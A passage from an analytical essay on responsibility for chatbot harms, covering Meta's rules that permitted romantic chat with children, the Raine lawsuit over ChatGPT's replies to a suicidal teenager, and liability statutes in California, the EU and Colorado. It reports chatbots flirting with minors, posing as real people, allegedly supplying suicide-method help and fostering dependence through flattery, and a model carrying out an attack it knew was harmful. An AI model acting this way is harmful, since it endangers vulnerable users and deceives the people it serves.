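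A chatbot trained on such a rule may seem to make no moral error of its own and only carry out the error of the people who wrote the rule. Soldiers accused of war crimes have similarly argued that they were only following orders. Article 33 of the Rome Statute, the treaty that set up the International Criminal Court, allows that defense only if the soldier was legally obliged to obey, he did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful.

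A human employee who flirted with children because Meta's standards allowed it would fail a moral version of this test, since the standards did not require anyone to flirt. Similarly, a soldier whose commander says he may shoot prisoners can't claim he was ordered to shoot them. Almost any adult would also know, without being told, that it is wrong to court an eight-year-old.

The chatbot's position depends on how the rule reached it. If a developer put the rule in the system prompt, the model would have both the rule and what it had learned from human writing, which includes a great deal of condemnation of adults who court children. Its situation would then be fairly close to the soldier's.

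Horwitz describes the standards as a guide for the people who build and train the models, which suggests that the rules could also affect a model through its training. Suppose a contractor rating replies to a child comes to a flirtatious one, sees that the standards allow it and gives it a passing score. Training on that score makes the model a little more likely to flirt with children, without the model ever being given the rule. JoJo similarly came to admire his father's cruelty without ever being ordered to be cruel.

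A developer could partly separate these possibilities by replaying the conversation with a new instruction that forbids romance with minors. If the chatbot stops, it was able to recognise the situation and follow a better standard, and the old permission explains much of what it did. If it keeps flirting, the tendency has become its own in the attributability sense, regardless of who put it there. Even a chatbot that stops has a flaw if it would start again when permitted, just as a babysitter would if they were kind to children only while the house rules required it.

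All this assumes that the chatbot has correctly identified the user as a child. Meta's examples state the child's age, but users often lie about their age, and a chatbot that mistakes a 12-year-old for an adult makes a factual misclassification. Hawley asked Meta what its chatbots do when a user's age is unknown. A sensible rule would have them treat any user who might be a child as a child.

### Is "negligence" too weak a word?

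People usually use the word "negligence" for dangers that somebody overlooked. It fits another part of Horwitz's reporting well. Thongbue Wongbandue was 76, had suffered a stroke in 2017 and had recently begun to have bouts of confusion. A Meta chatbot with the persona of a young woman flirted with him, assured him that she was real and gave him an address in New York. In March 2025 he hurried out to catch a train to meet her, fell, and died of his injuries. The standards contained no restriction on chatbots claiming to be real people or proposing meetings. Perhaps nobody at Meta had thought about what such an invitation could do to a confused old man, which would make the gap in the rules negligent. (In court his family would also have to show that the gap caused his fall.)

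The passages about children are different because somebody had thought about the conduct and approved it. But someone can approve conduct without recognising its harm, and the people who signed may have had very different states of mind.

One approver may never have opened the relevant pages. That would be negligent, a benighting act much like throwing away the treadmill's operating booklet. Another may have read them, realised that the rules could lead children to welcome sexual attention from adults, and signed because romantic chatbots keep people talking. That would be at least reckless. So many teenagers can use the product that a harm the rules allow is very likely to happen to someone, and an approver who saw the danger could hardly call it remote.

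A third approver may have read the passages and sincerely seen nothing wrong with them. This person would be morally ignorant, and on Rosen's view blameless unless the ignorance resulted from something they did knowing it was wrong. I find that very hard to accept here. On FitzPatrick's view, the approver resembles Mr. Potter, because better moral opinions were available everywhere, including in Meta's own policies.

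Current and former employees told Horwitz that the rules reflected Meta's emphasis on getting people to use its chatbots more. Two of them said that Zuckerberg had scolded managers for introducing digital companions too cautiously and had complained that safety restrictions made the chatbots boring. Meta did not comment on this. These accounts, together with the warnings from safety staff, suggest that senior people knew of a risk and accepted it. But the warnings in the New Mexico documents concerned minors' access to the companions, and nothing public shows that Zuckerberg saw the passages in the standards.

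Whoever drafted the lines about children cannot have overlooked them, so "negligence" is too weak a word for that person's conduct, though it may be the right word for some of the people who signed off on the rules.

### When everybody signs

The political theorist Dennis Thompson called it "the problem of many hands" when so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard to hold any of them responsible. Approval by several departments can create this problem even when everyone is conscientious. A lawyer checks whether a rule exposes the company to lawsuits, an engineer checks whether a model can follow it, and each may assume that somebody else has asked whether the rule is morally right.

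Judging the morality of Meta's rules was the chief ethicist's job, so the ethicist's signature is the hardest to excuse, assuming it covered these passages. The others who signed would have a better excuse for missing a subtle moral problem, but a lawyer doesn't need an ethicist to see that it is wrong to let a chatbot romance a child.

If any one department could have stopped the document by refusing to sign, then each signatory could have prevented the result alone. Having four signatories doesn't reduce each person's fault to a quarter, just as JoJo's crimes don't reduce his father's blame. If managers would have overruled an objection, a signatory contributed less to the outcome, but would still be at fault for vouching for a rule they should have rejected.

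New Mexico's First Judicial District Court faced a similar question about companies when Meta pointed out that other social media platforms also harm teenagers. The court held that Meta still had a duty to abate the nuisance. It reduced Meta's payment to reflect its market share, but did not treat the other companies' conduct as a reason to judge Meta's less harshly.

Of the people involved, the contractors who apply a rulebook are most like the soldier. A contractor who scored flirtatious replies as acceptable had no part in writing the rule and might have lost the job by objecting. That partly excuses the contractor, and none of the approvers has as good an excuse. Contractors also need a way to report a bad rule to someone who can change it, because they see the examples most often and are otherwise the least able to do anything about them.

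### Rules that ask a model to refuse

In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution for its general-access Claude models, and it also uses the document in training. Anthropic mostly explains its reasons instead of listing rules, but it keeps a few absolute prohibitions, including one on producing child sexual abuse material. It wants Claude to be able to refuse instructions as a conscientious objector, even those from Anthropic. In a passage about illegitimate seizures of power, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters.

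This freedom has limits, because Anthropic wants Claude to put safety, meaning not undermining legitimate human oversight, above its other ethical judgements when they conflict. Claude may decline to take part in something wrong, but it should not deceive or sabotage the people responsible for it. In a case like Meta's, declining would be enough, and a chatbot can refuse to flirt with a child without undermining that oversight.

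Anthropic holds Claude to a higher standard for what it does on its own initiative than for what somebody has asked it to do. It compares Claude to a financial adviser, who is more to blame for moving a client's money into bad investments unasked than for doing so on the client's instructions. On this view, instructions can reduce Claude's responsibility but don't always remove it.

Giving a model this discretion weakens the excuse that it had no choice, if a model can have excuses at all. But written permission to refuse does little if the model can't recognise what it ought to refuse, or if its training rewards it for going along. Mythos 5 could write that an attack would harm real people and then carry it out, and telling it that it was allowed to stop would not have improved its behaviour much.

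Courtenage would object that this kind of discretion is still part of the design, because the developer who invites a model to use its judgement also trained that judgement. The objection is weaker when the model can reach conclusions its developer did not want. If Claude refused an instruction from Anthropic on moral grounds, that would be some evidence that its judgement does not simply follow the company's wishes, but only weak evidence, because Anthropic also trained it to refuse.

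Giving a model discretion may affect whether the model is excused, but it doesn't give the developer a new excuse. A bank that tells its staff to act ethically but pays them only for sales can't blame them alone when they mislead customers. Similarly, a company that writes an admirable constitution and then rewards its chatbot for keeping teenagers talking is responsible for what the chatbot learns from that reward.

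Publishing the rules helps, because anyone can compare a public document such as Anthropic's constitution or OpenAI's Model Spec with what the model does. Meta removed its rule about children only after a reporter asked about it, and probably would have removed it within a day if the rule had been public. But letting a model use its own judgement makes errors harder to correct. Meta could find and delete its bad sentence within days, but when a model forms a bad judgement from general principles, there is no sentence to delete.

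## The Raine lawsuit: is a changed safety rule evidence of negligence?

OpenAI's published rules prohibited the harm at issue in *Raine v. OpenAI*, whereas Meta's staff had written that a harmful reply to a child was acceptable. But OpenAI had rewritten its rules twice in the eleven months before a teenager's death, and his parents argue that the changes show the company was at fault.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. Over the following months he told it about his anxiety and then about thoughts of suicide. He died by suicide on April 11, 2025. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. In October their lawyers, Edelson, Wade-Scott and colleagues, filed a *First Amended Complaint* (2025). The parents allege that ChatGPT gave their son information about methods, offered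 to help him write a note, and discouraged him from leaving a sign that would have alerted his family. No court has decided whether these allegations are true or whether OpenAI is liable.

### Three versions of the rule

The parents say OpenAI first required ChatGPT to refuse to discuss self-harm, then told it to stay in such conversations, and finally asked it only to take care. OpenAI's documents support part of this account.

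| | What the parents allege | What OpenAI wrote |
|---|---|---|
| July 2022 | ChatGPT had to refuse any discussion of suicide or self-harm. | The assistant should refuse requests for content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm. |
| May 2024 | OpenAI dropped the refusal and made staying in the conversation the main instruction. | The model "must not encourage or enable self-harm". By default it should also support distressed users, point them to help and not "change or quit the conversation". |
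| February 2025 | OpenAI took self-harm off its list of disallowed content and only urged caution. | The prohibition remains binding, under the heading "Take extra care in risky situations". The instruction never to quit the conversation has a lower rank. |

The parents read the 2022 guidelines more broadly than the wording allows. A boy who writes that he wants to die isn't asking for content that promotes suicide, so the guidelines don't clearly require ChatGPT to refuse to answer him.

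In OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2024), the prohibition on enabling self-harm is a "rule" that neither users nor the companies that build on the model can override. The instruction to stay in the conversation is a "default" that they can change. The lawyers' summary, a *News Alert* (2025), reverses this order by calling the prohibition secondary. OpenAI's examples show what it meant by staying in the conversation. When a user asks about methods of self-harm, the model should decline. When a user says he might kill himself, it should acknowledge his feelings and give him the number of a crisis line (988 in the United States). One reply that OpenAI marks as bad changes the subject because the topic is uncomfortable.

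Jay Edelson, one of the family's lawyers, considers the two instructions contradictory. *OpenAI Removed Safeguards Before Teen's Suicide, Amended Lawsuit Claims* (Ostrovsky, 2025) reports him saying that giving a computer contradictory rules is bound to cause problems. But crisis-line volunteers follow both instructions when they talk to callers for as long as they need and never help them hurt themselves. Edelson's better point is that a model may learn to stay in a conversation by agreeing if its developer also rewards agreeable replies during training.

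As the parents allege, OpenAI (2025) left self-harm out of a section on disallowed content in the revision of February 12, 2025. OpenAI put it in the section on risky situations, but that section also contains the rule against helping someone build a bomb, so the placement is hardly a sign of leniency. The self-harm and bomb rules both have "platform" authority, the same rank as the rule on copyright. The instruction never to quit a conversation has only "user" authority, so a user could override it.

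The texts therefore give little support to the claim that OpenAI stopped prohibiting help with suicide. They do show a change of approach, from a short refusal to a long supportive conversation. This may well be safer, because people do get around refusals, but only if the model can keep recognising what it must not say.

### Whether the rule reached the model

A court would also need to know whether the changed wording affected ChatGPT's replies. OpenAI wrote in May 2024 that it had not yet used the Model Spec in its current form, although it had based parts of it on earlier training documents. GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used, came out five days after that statement. OpenAI intended the Model Spec mainly as guidance for the people who train models with human feedback. The parents would need OpenAI's training records to show that a sentence in the document shaped the model.

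The lawyers' strongest evidence about the February revision is the timing. According to their *News Alert*, Adam Raine went from a few dozen chats a day in January to about 300 in April, and the share containing self-harm language rose from 1.6% to 17%. But the revision did not introduce the instruction not to quit such conversations, which was already in the Spec when he began using ChatGPT. A boy in a worsening crisis might also have written more under any rules. The increase would be better evidence if the parents could show that OpenAI retrained the model on the new text in those weeks.

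If ChatGPT replied as the parents allege, its worst replies violated both versions of the Model Spec. That weakens the argument about the rewritten rule but strengthens the simpler argument that OpenAI released a model that didn't reliably follow its rules. The parents cite OpenAI's own tests, in which GPT-4o scored 100% at handling requests for self-harm instructions in single messages but 73.5% in conversations with several turns. Harder test cases may explain part of the drop, but on the day the parents sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. It wrote that it had "learned over time" that this could happen, and the negligence claim depends heavily on whether it learned this before April 2025.

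The parents also allege that Altman brought the launch forward to beat Google by a day and that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into a week. If so, OpenAI could have been negligent even if it had never changed its safety rules.

### The 377 flagged messages

OpenAI runs moderation software that scores messages for self-harm, violence and other categories. The parents allege that it flagged 377 of their son's messages for self-harm, rising from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. They say that ChatGPT's memory had also recorded his age. Fortune (2025) reports that the chatbot sometimes offered crisis resources but often didn't. According to the parents, OpenAI's systems never stopped a conversation.

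This allegation matters more to the question of excuse than the wording of the rules does. If it is true, OpenAI's systems detected the danger during the conversations, so it is hard to excuse either the chatbot or the company on the grounds of ignorance of the facts, though that excuse works differently for each.

The moderation software and the chatbot are separate programs, and a flag in one doesn't necessarily change what the other writes. But ChatGPT's own replies, as the parents quote them, show that it had recognised what he was considering. It also gave him appropriate advice on some occasions, so its training had apparently left it able to do so. Like Mythos 5, it apparently had the right standard but didn't always apply it. If a chatbot can have an excuse at all, ChatGPT's would have to be that the long conversation had weakened its safeguards, rather than that it didn't know.

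OpenAI could reply that no person knew, since the parents describe automatic scores and don't name an employee who read them. The benefits agency likewise had a record of the cold flat that no reviewer looked at. An agency or company is still responsible if it arranges things so that nobody looks, and a developer that has built a detector can't claim that detection was impossible. Building no detector wouldn't have been legally safer for OpenAI, because failing to look for a foreseeable danger can also be negligent.

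Only 181 of the 377 flags scored above 50% confidence, and 23 scored above 90%. A single doubtful flag might come from a novelist or a worried friend, and a company can't call an ambulance for each one. But 23 near-certain flags on one 16-year-old's account are stronger grounds for intervening. The last photograph he uploaded showed that he was in immediate danger. If the parents are right that the software gave it a score of 0%, the software also made at least one serious factual misclassification.

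If OpenAI misclassified a harm morally, it did so in deciding what should happen after a flag. The parents point out that ChatGPT would refuse to reproduce a copyrighted book. Their comparison is a little unfair, because refusing a request is easier than deciding when to interrupt a conversation, and OpenAI's rules required a refusal in both cases. But if a company reliably enforces its copyright rule and lets self-harm flags accumulate without acting on them, it has in effect treated self-harm as less important than copyright infringement, whatever its employees believe.

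### What a precaution may cost

California's standard instructions for product cases tell jurors to judge reasonable care by weighing the likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it. Judge Learned Hand expressed this idea as a formula in 1947, in a case about a barge that had broken loose. Omitting a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of the harm that it would prevent, and L is the size of the loss.

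Suppose that a chatbot company's software identifies 100,000 users a year whose messages repeatedly suggest suicide. The company could have a trained person review each case and offer help, at $300 per user. Suppose this would save the life of one user in 20,000, and that a court values a life at $10 million. P × L is then $10 million divided by 20,000, or $500 per user. Since $300 is less than $500, it is negligent not to have the reviews. (All these numbers are invented, and jurors rarely do such arithmetic.)

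Another possible precaution is to end every conversation as soon as someone mentions suicide. The programming might cost $1 per user. Suppose this rule would prevent the same number of deaths, but one user in 16,000 would die because the chatbot cut them off before they found help. Those deaths add $625 per user to the burden, for a total of $626, so the company should reject the precaution. A careful company therefore has to count the harm a safety rule does as well as the harm it prevents.

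The calculation should also include privacy. eWeek's *Lawsuit Alleges OpenAI Relaxed ChatGPT Guardrails Before Teen's Death* quotes suicide prevention expert Shelby Rowe, who warned that having people moderate such conversations would raise privacy concerns. If the jury valued the privacy lost to human review at $250 per user, the burden of review would rise to $550, and the company would no longer be negligent for omitting it.

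When a software bug keeps a crisis message from appearing, the parties agree that this is bad and argue about how likely the bug was and how much a test would have cost. If the error is moral, they may disagree about what belongs in the formula. A company that regards longer conversations as valuable in themselves will count any interruption as a burden, and one that sees a user's dependence on the chatbot as loyalty will leave that dependence out of L.

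The company can't settle these questions by its own standards. Jurors decide how bad a harm is, so a developer can't lower L by sincerely caring less about it. Gideon Rosen might excuse an engineer who, through no fault of his own, saw nothing wrong with the design, but a negligence court would not, because it asks what a reasonable company would have seen.

The flags matter because they raise P. A random ChatGPT user is very unlikely to die by suicide in a given month, so a burdensome precaution may be unreasonable if applied to every user. The same precaution may be well justified for a boy whose messages the software has flagged hundreds of times.

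### Whether the design was defective

The parents also claim strict liability for defective design, which applies only if a chatbot counts as a product. California has two tests for defective design, and a plaintiff can win under either.

Under the consumer-expectation test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when someone uses it in an intended or foreseeable way. California courts restrict the test to cases that jurors can judge from everyday experience. Car brakes that fail at low speed are an easy case. A homework assistant that helps a child harm himself may be another, since parents can see that this is unacceptable without an engineer's explanation. OpenAI could answer that ordinary people have no clear expectations about how a language model should handle a months-long conversation about despair.

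For subtler moral errors, the test has the same weakness as Delphi's crowd. A design could pass because the public makes the same mistake as the chatbot. If most consumers expect a chatbot to take their side, for example, one that flatters them meets their expectations.

The risk-utility test asks whether the dangers of a design outweigh its benefits. Jurors consider how grave and likely the harm is, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what its drawbacks would have been. Once the plaintiff has shown that the design caused the injury, California requires the manufacturer to prove that the benefits outweighed the dangers. In the Raine case, OpenAI might therefore have to justify its decision to keep the model talking, and the parents would not have to prove that the decision was wrong.

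The old refusal rule would help the parents under this test because it suggests that another design was feasible. But it doesn't show that the other design was better, since it might have left more people without help. The parents could also propose a design between a curt refusal and an endless conversation. According to their complaint, a group of clinicians recommended in September 2025 that ChatGPT respond to suicidal thoughts by stating that it isn't human and directing the user to a trusted person or a crisis line. OpenAI could also have let the model continue the conversation while a separate program blocked any information about suicide methods.

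In the narrow sense, a malfunction is a departure from the design, like a badly made battery in one phone, which lawyers call a manufacturing defect. A model that violates its written rules is harder to classify. OpenAI didn't want the replies that the parents describe, so in one sense the product failed to work as designed. But every user of the same version of GPT-4o had the same model, so the fault wasn't an error in making one copy. The parents treat it as a design defect, which seems right because the training and safeguards are as much a part of the design as the written rules are.

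### OpenAI's defence

In its November 2025 answer to the complaint, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death and attributed any harm at least partly to his misuse of the product. Its terms of use required users under 18 to have a parent's consent, and prohibited using ChatGPT for self-harm or bypassing its protective measures. OpenAI also wrote that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had experienced suicidal thoughts for years before using it.

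The misuse argument is weak because manufacturers generally have to plan for foreseeable misuse. The safety rules provide their strongest evidence against OpenAI on this point, because a company that has written instructions for conversations about suicide, with sample replies, can't claim that it never expected such conversations. This is true whether the instructions got better or worse. Because the changes to the safety rules came before the death, the rules of evidence that exclude later repairs don't exclude them.

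The terms of use don't help much more. A ban on using ChatGPT for self-harm asks a person in crisis to protect himself by keeping a contract. The age requirement would be a better defence if OpenAI had had no idea how old he was, but the parents allege that ChatGPT had stored his age. (A California statute now bars developers from arguing that the AI acted autonomously, but OpenAI's defence doesn't rest on that claim.)

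Causation is the most serious obstacle for the parents. Under California law, they must prove that OpenAI's conduct was a substantial factor in the death, though not the only cause. This is difficult because suicide usually has several causes, and courts have traditionally been reluctant to hold one party liable for another person's decision to die. If the parents rely on the changed rule, they must show that it affected ChatGPT's training, that the training affected its replies, and that the replies contributed to the death. If they argue instead that OpenAI should have acted on the flags, they only have to show that an intervention would probably have made a difference.

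OpenAI also has a clinical argument for its rules. It believes that ChatGPT can give people a supportive space to work through their feelings and guide them to friends, family or professionals. Research on people has generally found no sign that asking someone about suicidal thoughts makes suicide more likely, and a refusal can feel like one more rejection. This is a good defence of the sentence about not quitting the conversation, but it doesn't justify answering questions about methods, because clinicians who advise staying with a suicidal patient don't mean giving him whatever he asks for.

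### Recklessness or intent

The parents first accused OpenAI of reckless indifference. Their lawyers now allege intentional misconduct, which could increase the damages, according to Ostrovsky. Edelson told Ostrovsky that OpenAI had relaxed its safeguards in an "intentional decision" to "prioritize engagement".

The word "intentional" can be misleading here. OpenAI certainly meant to change its rules, but it doesn't follow that it meant anyone to be hurt, and the lawyers don't need to prove that it did. By Ostrovsky's account, they must prove that OpenAI knew of the risks and disregarded them, which is recklessness in the moral sense. California law also allows punitive damages for a "conscious disregard" of other people's safety, if the plaintiff has clear and convincing evidence of it.

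The rule changes alone are poor evidence of such a state of mind. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) explains the February revision as a commitment to customisation, transparency and intellectual freedom, with guardrails against real harm. In a later explanation of the Model Spec, OpenAI wrote that it aims to benefit users rather than to pursue revenue or "non-beneficial time-on-site". A company's public account of its motives is weak evidence, but the parents have so far inferred the opposite motive mainly from the timing and from what OpenAI stood to gain.

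The lawsuit gives the parents a way to obtain OpenAI's internal records, which outsiders normally never see and which could settle the matter. If they show that an employee warned that the model gave dangerous answers in long conversations, and a manager replied that fixing this would reduce usage, the parents would have strong evidence of recklessness. If they show instead that clinicians recommended the new wording and nobody knew about the problem with long conversations, the change might have been reasonable, and the parents would have to rely on the rushed testing and the unused flags.

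OpenAI must also have known about the relevant danger. In April 2026, federal judge Richard Seeborg refused to halt another lawsuit over ChatGPT's alleged role in a death. According to Daily Journal, he reasoned that a failure-to-warn claim depends on the specific risks a defendant knew of, which may differ between self-harm and harm to others. The 377 flags concern self-harm, the danger at issue in the Raine case.

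### What OpenAI had to put right

As with the flattering update, OpenAI had a duty to correct the problem whether or not it was found to be at fault. That duty began, at the latest, when the parents showed the company their son's conversations.

OpenAI promised stronger safeguards for long conversations, better responses to users in crisis, and parental controls, and it later added emotional reliance on AI to its standard safety tests. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), the parents want mandatory age verification, parental consent for minors, and an automatic end to conversations about suicide methods. Their lawyers object that the parental controls are optional and so depend on parents who may not know their child is in danger. They also complain that OpenAI has not restored its 2022 refusal rule.

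Restoring that rule would probably do less than the lawyers suggest. The alleged replies violated OpenAI's existing rules, and a stricter rule would not help if the model stopped following it after several hundred messages. It would be more useful to test the model in conversations as long as users' real ones and to make sure that repeated flags lead to action. Age verification addresses a different weakness, but it would have told OpenAI little in this case if ChatGPT already had his age.

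### The case in December 2026

More than a year after the parents sued, no jury had heard the case. On January 30, 2026, a San Francisco judge placed it in a coordinated proceeding with similar lawsuits against OpenAI. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) counted 13 cases, while National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) counted 12. Coordination lets one court handle the evidence and legal questions that the cases share, and it doesn't indicate which side is right.

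MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that Judge Ethan Schulman appointed the plaintiffs' lead lawyers in August. The proceeding is still growing, and KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published on December 1, describes one of the newer plaintiffs, a father in Lebanon whose 15-year-old son died. By then, no ruling had been reported on whether OpenAI was negligent or ChatGPT was defective.

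The most influential earlier decision came from a federal court in Florida. Megan Garcia sued Character Technologies, the company behind the companion app Character.AI, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024. The company asked the judge, Anne Conway, to dismiss the case, arguing that its chatbots' output was speech protected by the First Amendment. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) notes that she let most of the claims proceed. Conway was not prepared to treat the output as protected speech at that stage. She also accepted that the app could be a product for claims about its design, as opposed to the ideas its characters expressed.

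That distinction is difficult to apply to a moral error. If ChatGPT told a boy that his despair was reasonable, OpenAI's lawyers could call this an idea, while the parents' lawyers could call it the result of training a model to validate its users. The Raine complaint relies heavily on the second argument and discusses at length ChatGPT's memory, flattery and habit of prolonging conversations. A written rule about staying in a conversation fits this argument well because it is plainly a design decision.

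The *Garcia* ruling has limited force. Conway assumed for the sake of the motion that the mother's allegations were true, and a California court doesn't have to follow a Florida trial judge. Character Technologies agreed to settle in January 2026, so no jury decided whether its design was defective.

### Eight states sue over promises of safety

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share the same lawyers and large parts of their text. Florida had brought a similar suit in June.

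The states mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming that its products were safe when they were harmful, especially to children. Their examples of harm include encouraging or failing to discourage suicide, giving dangerous medical advice and reinforcing delusions. They cite the models' flattery and imitation of human emotion as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. They also accuse the company of collecting children's data without proper consent, and Iowa has a separate claim about how OpenAI tested autonomous agents. These claims, like the parents', are allegations.

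Officials are therefore treating a chatbot's agreeable manner as a choice the company can be held responsible for, much as they treated the design of social media. But a deception claim, unlike a negligence claim, concerns whether what OpenAI told the public was true, so the states may not need to prove what caused a particular death.

In a negligence case, OpenAI can point to its published rule against enabling self-harm as evidence that it took care. But the same rule could hurt the company in a deception case if it led parents to trust a model that OpenAI knew didn't always follow it.

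## What happens when the AI itself cannot be found at fault: a California statute and a mock-jury experiment

A court can order OpenAI to pay damages, but it can't order ChatGPT to pay them, because ChatGPT is not a person in law. If OpenAI turned out to be blameless too, nobody would answer for whatever harm the chatbot's replies had done. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that such cases would arise as machines began to learn from experience, and he called the result a "responsibility gap". In outline, his argument is this:

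1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, and control requires being able to predict how it will behave.
2. Nobody who builds or operates a learning machine can predict what it will do once it has learned more.
3. So its builders and operators are not responsible for what it then does.
4. The machine is not responsible either, because it isn't the kind of thing that can be.
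5. So nobody is responsible.

Matthias thought society could avoid the gap only by giving up such machines, which he considered unrealistic.

This argument applies to the taxi Tesber in one of its two histories, in which it keeps learning after release and loses its concern for people. No engineer chose or foresaw that change.

### The choice to release an unpredictable machine

The main reply is that the company chose to deploy a taxi that would keep changing. A man who keeps a tiger in his garden is responsible if it escapes and bites someone, even though he couldn't predict when or whom, because he chose to keep it and everyone knows roughly what tigers do. Matthias's first premise is therefore too strict. People can answer for a harm if they could foresee that kind of harm, even if they couldn't foresee the particular act. A developer that knows its system is unpredictable has a further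 reason to test it, limit what it can do, or keep it off the market.

Delphi's developers could not have predicted that it would approve of genocide "if it creates jobs", but they knew enough about that kind of error to test for it. The gap argument is even weaker against Meta, because its staff wrote that a chatbot was allowed to romance a child, and anyone could see that this was wrong without predicting how a learning machine would behave.

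The reply doesn't rule out harms for which nobody is to blame. A vaccine manufacturer knows that a few people in a million will react badly but can't tell which ones. It should answer for those reactions by explaining them and perhaps by paying, but it did nothing wrong by selling the vaccine. Similarly, a developer might release an unpredictable system after careful testing because it will do far more good than harm. The developer has to answer for that choice, but this doesn't show that the choice was a bad one. The law still has to decide who pays for harms that are nobody's fault.

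### What California's statute forbids

Companies could turn Matthias's argument into a legal defence by saying that the AI did the damage on its own. Air Canada tried something similar after its chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could book a full-fare flight to his grandmother's funeral and claim the bereavement discount later. The airline argued that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity" responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument and ordered the airline to pay $812.02. *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of a bill to ban such defences, describes the case and notes that no defendant had yet succeeded with one.

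California's Assembly Bill 316 took effect on January 1, 2026, as section 1714.46 of the state's Civil Code. It bars any defendant who "developed, modified, or used" an AI system that allegedly harmed someone from asserting that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The same section lists what a defendant may still do:

- raise any other affirmative defence (an argument that defeats or reduces a claim even if the plaintiff's allegations are true), including with evidence about causation or foreseeability;
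- present evidence that some other person or entity shares the fault.

The version that the committee analysed in June 2025 did not include these exceptions. The industry group TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce objected that a court might read that version as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved. According to the California Legislature's *AB 316* (2025), senators amended the bill on September 2 to clarify which defences and evidence it allows.

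Suppose the woman in the cold flat sues both the agency and the developer of its benefits assistant. Neither can argue that the assistant decided by itself that her loss was no harm. The developer can still argue that no reasonable test would have revealed the error, or that the agency was at fault because the assistant learned to ignore hardship from the agency's old files. The agency can argue that the developer should have checked those files. A lawyer might add that the assistant is an "entity" that shares the fault, but this repeats Air Canada's argument, and a court would very probably reject it.

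The statute therefore leaves much of the responsibility gap open. Matthias excused developers because they can't predict what a learning machine will do, and a developer in California can still argue that the harm was unforeseeable. The statute only bars the defence that the machine acted autonomously. That is still worthwhile, because developers can be responsible for harm even when the system itself is excused.

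Accountability shifts to those who built, modified, or deployed an AI system only if the injured person can prove a claim against one of them. The California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, which supported the bill, told the Senate committee that the bill would not make a plaintiff's case any easier to prove. The Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell's *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (2025) promises more than this, as does the law firm Baker Botts, which writes that accountability "shifts to those who built, modified, or deployed" the system.

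### Undiscoverable defects and missing updates in Europe

The European Union goes further by making manufacturers strictly liable for defective products. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) counts software as a product and covers products that reach the market after December 8, 2026. Member states have until December 9, 2026 to write it into national law, according to EU Monitor's *Directive 2024/2853*. Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts must take into account any ability the product has to keep learning after release. A company that sells a taxi that keeps learning is therefore still responsible for how that learning affects the taxi's safety.

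A manufacturer escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge available when the product went on the market or while it was under the manufacturer's control. This defence resembles Matthias's argument, but it is much stricter than a test of what the company itself foresaw. OpenAI could hardly have used it for the flattering update of April 2025, since researchers already had tests for sycophancy. The defence concerns scientific and technical knowledge and does not mention moral opinion, so it would probably not help a manufacturer to show only that every engineer in the industry sincerely thought flattery was harmless.

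Manufacturers also have a defence if the defect arose only after they released the product. They lose this defence if the product is still under their control and the defect comes from the lack of an update needed to keep it safe. "Control" includes being able to supply updates, as the developer of an online chatbot can. The directive thus attaches a price to neglecting forward-looking responsibility. A developer could release a safe system, do nothing wrong at the time, and become liable later because it failed to repair what had gone wrong. (The mere fact that a better version came out afterwards doesn't make the old one defective.)

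Moral misclassifications often cause harm that the directive doesn't cover. The directive provides compensation for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological damage, and some losses of property and data. It would cover the woman's hypothermia but not the loss of her fuel supplement.

### How Colorado divides the fault

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor approved in May 2026, has a narrower scope. It covers technology that materially influences important decisions about people, such as whether they get a job, a loan, a flat or a public benefit. It applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027.

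If such a decision leads to a claim under the state's anti-discrimination laws, a court must divide fault between the developer and the deployer, the business that uses the technology. Suppose a lender's software turns down applicants because of their race, and the court finds the developer 40% at fault and the lender 60%. The developer is responsible for its 40%. But it has no responsibility under this rule if the lender used the software in a way the developer had not intended, advertised or agreed to. The two companies also can't sign a contract that makes one pay for the other's discrimination.

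Like California, Colorado rules out the machine as an excuse. Using automated technology is no defence to a discrimination or consumer protection claim.

Colorado assigns no share of the fault to the software, so the companies' shares must add up to the whole. The statute doesn't explain how to measure relative fault. Someone deciding the case who thought the software deserved a third of the blame would have to divide that third among the companies.

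### A mock jury that could blame the machine

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) designed an experiment to find out where the AI's share of fault goes when jurors can't assign it to the AI. Real verdicts can't show this, because jurors never get to assign fault to an AI system. The results, reported in November 2026, came from 199 people in the United States who acted as mock jurors online, all with at least a bachelor's degree. Each judged two of four stories, which gave 398 records. In every story, somebody loses $100,000 and sues both the person who used an AI system and the company that developed and deployed it.

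- *Fake kidnapping.* A fan clones an influencer's voice with several tools, one of them an AI system, and posts the recordings. A scammer plays one to her husband, who pays a ransom without calling her.
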